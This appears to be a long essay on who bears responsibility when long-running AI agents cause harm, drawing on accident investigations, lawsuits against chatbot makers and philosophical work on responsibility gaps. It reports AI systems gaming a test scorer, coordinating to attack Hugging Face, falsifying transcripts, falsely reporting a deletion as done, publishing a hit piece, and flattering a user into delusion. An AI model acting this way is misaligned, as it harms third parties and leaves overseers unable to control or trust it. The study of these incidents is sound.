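A second explanation is that people accept a change because it happens slowly. The best-known experiments on this are in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). In the first, 76 people looked at pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the amount. Approving paid them 4% of the estimate, and rejecting it paid nothing. They had a 10% chance of being checked, and the penalty for approving an estimate that was more than 10% off was $5.

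For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Over the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved them 52% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had seen the sudden jump.

In a second experiment, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. Participants then estimated the contents of some jars themselves and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the slow rise seemed to change what people saw as well as what they would sign.

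These results are no longer safe to rely on. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original result. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims, and reports that Gino helped collect the data for all four of its studies and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data. *The Atlantic*'s *The Fraudulent Science of Success* reports that a Harvard Business School investigation found research misconduct by Gino in four papers. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and Gino denies wrongdoing. A lawyer arguing that gradual change excuses a user's inattention should not rely on the penny-jar results.

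Gino and Bazerman also cite older work by Daniel Simons, which found that people often miss gradual changes to a picture in front of them. That finding is about eyesight, though, and may not carry over to judging how an agent behaves.

Slowness explains less about the two accidents than it seems to. The Royal Majesty drifted gradually, but its officers' electronic map showed the ship on its planned track all the way to the sandbank. The real signs of trouble, such as red lights where there should have been none, appeared suddenly. At Dhahran, the error grew steadily inside a computer, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that the crew could see it growing. The heating agent's permission also widened in a single step, which the manager could have seen only by opening the memory file. The speed of a change therefore matters less for assigning responsibility than whether the change left a visible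 sign and who could have seen it.

### When people notice and carry on

People sometimes see a warning sign and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. A seal in a booster rocket had failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but each time they had explained it, and the shuttles had come home safely. They came to accept the risk of damage that had once alarmed them, and they judged the next case by the looser standard. Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed NASA's rules.

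Something similar may have happened on the Royal Majesty. The letters "SOL" and "DR" had appeared many times before, when something blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. These episodes, which the officers called "chopping", usually ended within minutes, and the officers had worked out a sequence of steps to keep the map from jumping in the meantime. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to the letters.

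The unapproved shut-off on day 34 could start the same process. It did no harm, so the manager had little reason to object, and another one in a later report would look normal.

Hindsight makes this pattern look more obvious than it was. After a disaster, investigators can identify the one tolerated problem that mattered, but they seldom count the many that led to nothing. Vaughan studied one organisation in depth and did not measure how often tolerated problems end badly. An agent that runs a building all winter will produce many odd but harmless log entries, and a manager who investigated all of them might save no work by using the agent. Letting one entry pass is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence would be much stronger if the manager had seen several unapproved shut-offs, or if the vendor had warned about them.

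### Blaming the nearest person

After a failure, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operators of an automated system absorb the blame, even when they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the pilots.

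The Royal Majesty fits this idea only in part. The NTSB listed the watch officers first in its statement of probable cause and singled out only the second officer, whom the cruise line let go after the accident. But the NTSB also blamed the company and the equipment, and it sent recommendations to both manufacturers. The second officer also had some control, and someone who ignores the lookouts and tells the captain about a buoy that nobody has seen deserves a good deal of blame under any theory. The idea fits the officers of the earlier watches better, because nothing at their usual position showed that the GPS had failed.

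The NTSB's reasoning is open to Elish's criticism in one respect. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, yet insists that the human operator "must have the primary responsibility for the navigation". It did ask for better alarms and automatic comparison of positions, which would make monitoring easier. Without them, an officer would take the blame for lapses that the research predicts.

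Dhahran does not fit at all. GAO found no fault with the battery's crew and traced the failure to the software and to officials' assumptions about running times. That may be because the crew had no visible warning to ignore. It may also be because Congress had asked about software.

Two official investigations can't show how common the tendency is. Both teams had months to work and access to the equipment, while an employer or a newspaper often reaches a view within days. In the heating case, the manager is the nearest human, and the vendor's lawyers would probably start with the report from day 34. Elish's idea is a reason to ask how much the manager could have done with that report, which listed a shut-off in an empty flat but not the broader note that had led to the shut-off.

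### Agents as monitors

A vendor might use a second agent to watch the first, since an agent does not get bored and could read every log entry at any hour. But in a group of agents, as in a group of people, each member can leave the checking to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model.

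In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times per model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the two weaker models.

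Another model then read the transcripts to see what the agents had done. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 points between runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted fixes, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of it. The agents mostly kept to the parts they were given, which is usually what a user wants.

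The link was weaker in a second task, where the models had to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. The gaps there ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program.

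Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building a product together. None had the job of watching another agent for weeks, so the size of these gaps doesn't show how well a monitoring agent would do. The results are still a reason not to count a second agent as a safeguard just because it is there. A monitor for the heating agent would need responsibility for the tenants' safety as well as the accuracy of the weekly report, the power to stop a shut-off, and access to the manager's original messages. If it had only the heating agent's notes, it would be like the autopilot on the Royal Majesty, which compared one set of dead reckoning with another.

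## Who has been held to account so far for long-running AI systems?

The NTSB and GAO could explain two slow failures without deciding who should pay, but courts have to decide that. So far, lawsuits over AI systems that people used for weeks or months have produced one important settlement, a few preliminary rulings and no known verdict. Most concern chatbots, which only talk, so the harm depends on what a person does next, whereas an agent can shut off the heating itself. Still, these suits are the closest courts have come to judging harm that built up through long use.

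### Conversations that lasted for months

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent about ten months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on an app called Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app's design had drawn a child into a dependent relationship and that the companies had not given proper warning. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

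In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. Google, which Garcia said had supplied the underlying technology, had to answer the claim that it was liable as a component manufacturer. In the heating case, the developer's role is roughly like Google's and the vendor's is like Character Technologies', so a plaintiff may be able to sue the developer as well as the vendor.

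At this early stage, however, a court assumes the plaintiff's version of the facts is true. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

The second well-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it.

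Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week for self-harm in December 2024, and more than twenty a week by April 2025. If that is right, OpenAI could have seen the build-up, and it had much better warning than the building manager, who had one line about an empty flat.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the suit, it argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The State of Florida, which describes the case in its own lawsuit, alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in the discussions. Both sides' accounts of ChatGPT's replies could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation.

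On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

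The post is strong evidence that the weakness exists, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, because it was published four months after his death and did not include the date of the discovery. OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have expected safeguards to weaken in cases where the harm occurred after August 2025.

No trial has taken place. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered *Raine* and similar suits to be handled together, although one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that the cases would be paused until a trial judge took over. By August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers,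 according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then.

Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, reports in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases all arise from one model, GPT-4o, and that the court found they raise common questions of law and fact. The cases may well share the question of whether GPT-4o's design was defective, but whether it caused a particular death is specific to each case, because each user had a different history and different conversations.

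### Is long use part of the wrong?

In *Raine*, the length of the conversations helps to explain how the safeguards failed. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's replies to prolong conversations because longer use brings in training data and sells more expensive subscriptions. It also says that the memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement".

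Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the suit's ten counts, along with a claim under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and court orders. A deceptive marketing claim may be easier to win than a wrongful death claim, since Florida would mainly have to prove that OpenAI's assurances of safety misled consumers, not that ChatGPT caused any one death.

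Florida's most detailed example of long use is Allan Brooks. His own suit against OpenAI appears beside *Raine* in California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern encryption. It urged him to alert government agencies and, when they didn't reply, suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. ChatGPT repeatedly assured Brooks that the theory was real when he asked.

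With these questions, Brooks was only asking the chatbot to check itself. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that his delusion ended when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had seen none of the earlier conversation and rated the theory very unlikely to be true. But when the newspaper gave Gemini and Claude the conversation so far to continue, they responded much as ChatGPT had. The accumulated text seems to have mattered more than the choice of model, as it did for the trading agents that inherited another model's drift.

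Florida's statistics are less useful on this point. The complaint cites an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's exchanges with Brooks and flattery in 91%. These are averages, so a court cannot tell from them whether ChatGPT became more flattering over the weeks or was like that from the start. The complaint also cites a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time per day with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more.

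Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Delusions usually take more than one message to develop, but these claims seem to rest mainly on what OpenAI told the public.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

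In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One of the resulting lawsuits alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that Adams was spying on him. Her legal position was much like that of the tenant in the heating case, because both were third parties to someone else's long use of an AI system.

There are two suits over these deaths. The executor of Adams' estate is suing in the coordinated California proceeding, and Soelberg's estate is a plaintiff in a separate case. OpenAI has failed to stop the separate case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That lets the claim continue but does not settle who is responsible.

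OpenAI's defence in another third-party case relies on foreseeability. A woman is suing it over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a student who had used ChatGPT killed two people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the student planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A vendor whose agent harms a third party would find that harder to argue, since it has to foresee a fault in its own product rather than a stranger's crime, and the heating vendor knew about the fault from day 41.

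In April 2026, a California judge went a little further by intervening while the alleged harm was still going on. A woman had sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT was fuelling her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The order did not make OpenAI liable. But unlike compensation, such an order can interrupt a build-up before the worst happens. The tenant could not have asked for one because they didn't know anything was building up.

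### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an AI agent did harm that its user says nobody ordered. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. It ran on OpenClaw, the program Summer Yue had used for email. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change because the project wants a human to answer for each contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

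The operator, the person who had set up the agent, later came forward anonymously and said the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator reported giving it its own accounts, scheduling it to look for projects and propose changes, and then mostly leaving it alone, apart from short replies to its messages. A file describing the agent's character included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator could not say when some of those lines were added. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.

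If this account is true, the incident resembles the heating case in that the agent had a loose standing instruction, little supervision, and a file that may have changed along the way. Otherwise, somebody used an agent to insult a stranger and then blamed the software. These two possibilities look alike from the outside. The agent had also used models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything it had done.

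No publicly known lawsuit or penalty followed. To sue, Shambaugh would first have had to identify the operator. A US libel claim also requires a false statement of fact, and courts often treat accusations about someone's motives as opinion. The operator may therefore have escaped liability for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira, Chris Wendler and colleagues, describes how researchers deliberately provoked similar trouble at about the same time. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead or confuse a small group of agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. In one case, someone who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its own email set-up and reported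 success, although the message was still on the mail provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was responsible for that: the person who made the request, the owner who had not restricted who could give the agent orders, the developers who let the agent software run almost any command, or the company that trained the model. They do not choose among these. They conclude that accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm are unresolved, and ask lawyers and policymakers to take up the question urgently.

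The researchers were looking for failures, so their eleven case studies are weak evidence of how often agents fail. They are useful for assigning responsibility because they include a requester who is neither the user nor the victim. If a plumber had emailed the heating agent to say that a shut-off was fine, the tenant would have had a fourth possible defendant.

### How a request for help became an attack

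In the most serious case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No one outside OpenAI had requested the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how the attack grew.

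OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test, each meant to work on its own task in isolation. The test's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in the process some found a way to leave messages for one another.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task starts a message board and asks for help; within a few hours, more than 50 agents have sent over a thousand messages |
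| 9 July | A second agent with the same task starts to coordinate others; by the evening, most activity goes into ways of deceiving the system that scores the test |
| 10 July | OpenAI launches more agents, and many of them find the board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins; by the afternoon, about 700 agents are taking part |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |

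About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The board served as a shared memory, so a new agent could read what others had tried and continue from there. The project therefore did not depend on any one agent. Even the main coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

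Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, just as nobody told the heating agent to shut off a tenant's heating. But responsibility is simpler here in one way, because OpenAI was the developer, vendor and user. It trained the models, built the set-up and gave the agents their tasks. The law does not treat the 1,200 agents as parties, so dividing the blame among them would not reduce OpenAI's share.

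METR's account is good evidence of how the attack grew, but it has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the investigated agents had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, although METR says its report points out any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators studied what the agents did and did not assess whether OpenAI had taken proper care.

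### California's suit over Hugging Face

State officials took up the question of care within weeks. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

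The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", not simply a case of agents going rogue, because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

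According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Not all of them were earlier warnings, because the total includes the attack itself, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). California also describes attacks that OpenAI and others identified only afterwards. To prove foreseeability, the state will have to establish how many of the incidents OpenAI knew about before July. The alleged signs in the preceding weeks may be better evidence than the total.

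California relies on two legal theories, unfair competition and public nuisance. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI tested unsafely and misled the public about its safeguards. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a town's air. One break-in at one company does not fit that definition neatly, which may be why the state stresses the wider danger in its complaint. It lists attacks on code databases, public information sites and foreign government databases of health information, and argues that anything connected to the internet could be next.

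The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be:

- 80 incidents × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000

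That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. But court orders about how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the money. The penalties also wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, arranged an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That argument could help OpenAI if the company shows that its precautions were no worse than its competitors'. It also helps California, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major lab has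 identified it. California also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material, while OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

### The questions still open

| Case | Who faced a claim | Main theories | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
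| *Raine* and related cases | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Lead lawyers approved in August 2026 |
| Florida's suit | OpenAI companies, Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Filed in June 2026 |
| Shambaugh | Nobody | None | No known legal action |
| California's suit | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Filed in November 2026 |

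Plaintiffs have sued the companies behind these systems, not the people who used them. One reason is money, but there were also few users to sue. In *Garcia* and *Raine* the user was the victim, Soelberg was dead, Shambaugh's operator was anonymous, and at Hugging Face the user was OpenAI. No court in these cases has had to choose between a vendor with a faulty product and a living, identifiable user who was careless with it, as a court hearing the tenant's claim would.

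Conway's ruling in *Garcia* leaves open whether an AI system still counts as a product once a court has heard all the evidence, and it concerned a chat app rather than an agent that takes actions. No verdict has established that safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are a defect. Courts also haven't decided whether a company has a duty to step in when it can see danger building up, as the Raines say OpenAI could. Because *Garcia* settled, no court has decided how to divide a loss between the company that supplied the technology and the one that sold the app.

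## Can anyone be blamed when each step looked harmless?

A court could make the vendor pay for the tenant's belongings without finding that anyone was to blame. Blame is harder to establish, because each person involved can say that their step looked harmless at the time. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a harm that several people helped to cause can be nobody's fault, first with government departments in mind and later with computers.

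### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "many hands" problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about government decisions to which many officials contribute. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. A minister may have had no way of knowing about a clerk's mistake, and blaming the whole department treats the clerk who objected like the clerk who went ahead.

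Thompson preferred to judge each official personally, by a causal test and a volitional one. On this view, officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance does not excuse officials who are at fault for being ignorant.

The manager and the vendor both meet the causal test, at least in the loose sense that matters for blame. The volitional test is harder to apply because the manager did not know that the agent had broadened its permission, and the vendor knew about the fault but not about this building.

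Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem into computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, explain, Nissenbaum started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Nissenbaum then described four barriers that keep anyone from stepping forward to accept blame:

- Many hands make it hard to see who caused the harm.
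- Talk of "bugs" makes it hard to see the fault, because developers can present errors as unavoidable. The vendor could call over-general permissions a quirk of language models.
- Using the computer as a scapegoat hides the people involved. "The agent decided to turn off the heating" is an example.
- Ownership without liability lets a software company keep its rights in a product while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for the results.

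Someone may still deserve blame even when these barriers make it hard to assign. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility "void", in which no individual is responsible for an outcome, from "fragmented" responsibility, in which individuals are responsible for different features of it. The heating case looks more like fragmented responsibility. The manager may be responsible for leaving the agent unsupervised after a warning, and the vendor for leaving a known fault in place, without either being responsible for everything that led to the flood.

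### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines do create a void. With an ordinary machine, the maker's operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do. This gives the operator control, and responsibility comes with control. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, because everybody knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. According to Matthias, this arrangement breaks down when a machine learns in use:

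1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts by, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot foresee.
3. The maker therefore cannot predict or control what the machine will do in a particular case.
4. The operator often can't either, because the machine is too fast, has better information, or does a job for which human supervision would cost too much.
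5. So there are some machine actions for which nobody can justly bear responsibility.

Society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic. In one example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the maker for this error, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

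The second and third steps fit the heating agent badly. Matthias was mainly thinking of neural networks that keep adjusting their internal weights, so that nobody can look up what they have learned. The heating agent's model stayed the same, and its new habit came from five notes in ordinary language. Like the older expert systems that Matthias contrasts with neural networks, the agent stores information in a form people can inspect and correct. A manager who could open the memory file had some control over what the agent would do next, even if nobody could predict exactly how the notes would affect its behavior. Matthias's argument is stronger for products that hide some memories from the user, and for agents with thousands of notes.

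Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning about their dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. The warning may be the main point for an agent that works for weeks. The vendor could not predict everything its agents would do, but from day 41 it could have told customers how those agents tend to go wrong.

In reply to the gap argument, Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the chain of human choices behind an AI system never breaks. People choose the model's training goal and data, the product's instructions and safeguards, what to ask the system to do, and how closely to watch the results. Each person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. On this view, unforeseeable behaviour reduces blame but doesn't break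 the chain.

This is a good reason to keep looking for the people behind an agent's actions. But it is easier to find a choice someone made than to show that the choice was wrong. The manager's remark on day 9 was deliberate and belongs in the chain, but it was also sensible. Hilbert admits that the framework leaves some problems open, including how much responsibility each party bears when many people build one system.

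In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, opposing both the pessimists who would halt AI because of it and the optimists who hope to bridge it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame, so there is still no gap.

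The second half of the dilemma works for a lightning strike but is less convincing for a product that a company chose to sell and a person chose to use. Even if neither is to blame, the tenant can reasonably want an explanation and some money. A European Commission report that Danaher cites treats having nobody to blame, nobody to explain the harm publicly and nobody to pay for it as separate gaps. An insurer could close the last gap by paying the tenant's €40,000, but there would still be nobody to blame.

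Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can exist and thinks some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People cope by convincing themselves that the choice was not tragic, by leaving it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the result. Leaving the choice to a machine may spare people some of the burden, but only if they accept that nobody will be fully responsible, which Danaher says is sometimes worth it.

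The heating agent did not face a tragic choice, since it could have kept the flat warm by burning some more fuel. Danaher's argument would apply better if the boiler had been failing and the agent could have kept only one of two flats above freezing.

### Acts that do harm only together

People who contribute to a harm sometimes argue that their own part made no noticeable difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the "harmless torturers" to show what is wrong with this excuse. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns up that victim's pain in a thousand steps, each too small to notice, until the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns up the pain of all thousand victims by one of these tiny steps. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

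The new method is surely no better than the old one. Parfit explains, in a passage quoted by the New Statesman, that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) defends this view, on which an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own contribution is negligible.

This probably doesn't carry over to people who don't know about one another. The torturers all do the same thing for the same purpose, whereas the manager, the vendor and the developer in the heating case did different things at different times, and none of them wanted a flood. Petersson sees two main possibilities for what makes acts form a set. The acts may have to be related to one another, for example through a common plan, in which case these three do not form a set. Or each act may have to have some causal link to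 the harm. That would include all three, but perhaps also those of the plumber who ran the pipes along an outside wall and the tenant who went away.

Blame seems to depend partly on what a person knew. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, a chapter on when people may use force against someone who would do a tiny harm to each of many victims, suggests that the answer can depend on what other people are doing. Similarly, a loose permission does little harm if the agent's software applies it narrowly and much more if the software applies it more broadly. The vendor knew about the fault in the software, but the manager could take it into account only after learning of it.

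Parfit later withdrew the claim about sets. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment, which weighs harms by how likely they are, handles seemingly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's approach.

Risk suits the heating case better than sets do, because the earlier steps were not small pieces of the flood. They made a harmful shut-off more likely. Suppose that the vendor's agents look after 5,000 buildings, and that its delay gives each one a 1 in 5,000 chance of a €40,000 flood. The expected loss is:

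- for one building: €40,000 ÷ 5,000 = €8
- for all of them: €8 × 5,000 = €40,000, or one flood on average

A single manager could reasonably ignore a risk worth €8, but the vendor can't use that excuse because it decides for all 5,000 buildings at once.

AI could still produce a case closer to the harmless torturers. If a developer trains its next model on user ratings, thousands of people who each reward an agent for not asking questions could together produce a model that asks too rarely. They don't know one another, and no single rating makes a noticeable difference. It would be odd to blame any of them for a later flood. It would make much more sense to blame the developer, since it collected the ratings and could see the pattern.

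### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) assigns responsibility without looking for a faulty step. It deals with networks of people, organisations and programs in which morally neutral steps add up to a good or bad outcome. Floridi proposes that everyone in the network who helped cause the outcome should be fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. A party can overturn this default, for example by showing that it took no part in what happened.

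Floridi based this on strict liability, backpropagation and common knowledge. Backpropagation is a way of training neural networks that sends information about an error back through the network to adjust its connections. With common knowledge, all the participants know in advance that they will answer for the outcome, and know that the others know it too, so they have a reason to watch what the whole group is doing.

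In the heating case, this would make the manager, the vendor and the developer each fully responsible for the flood. None of them could escape responsibility by pointing out that the others also contributed, which is useful when there are many parties and a long record. The result sounds harsh, but Floridi mainly wants the network to behave better next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly distinguishes working out who was at fault for an accident from working out what someone ought to do in future.

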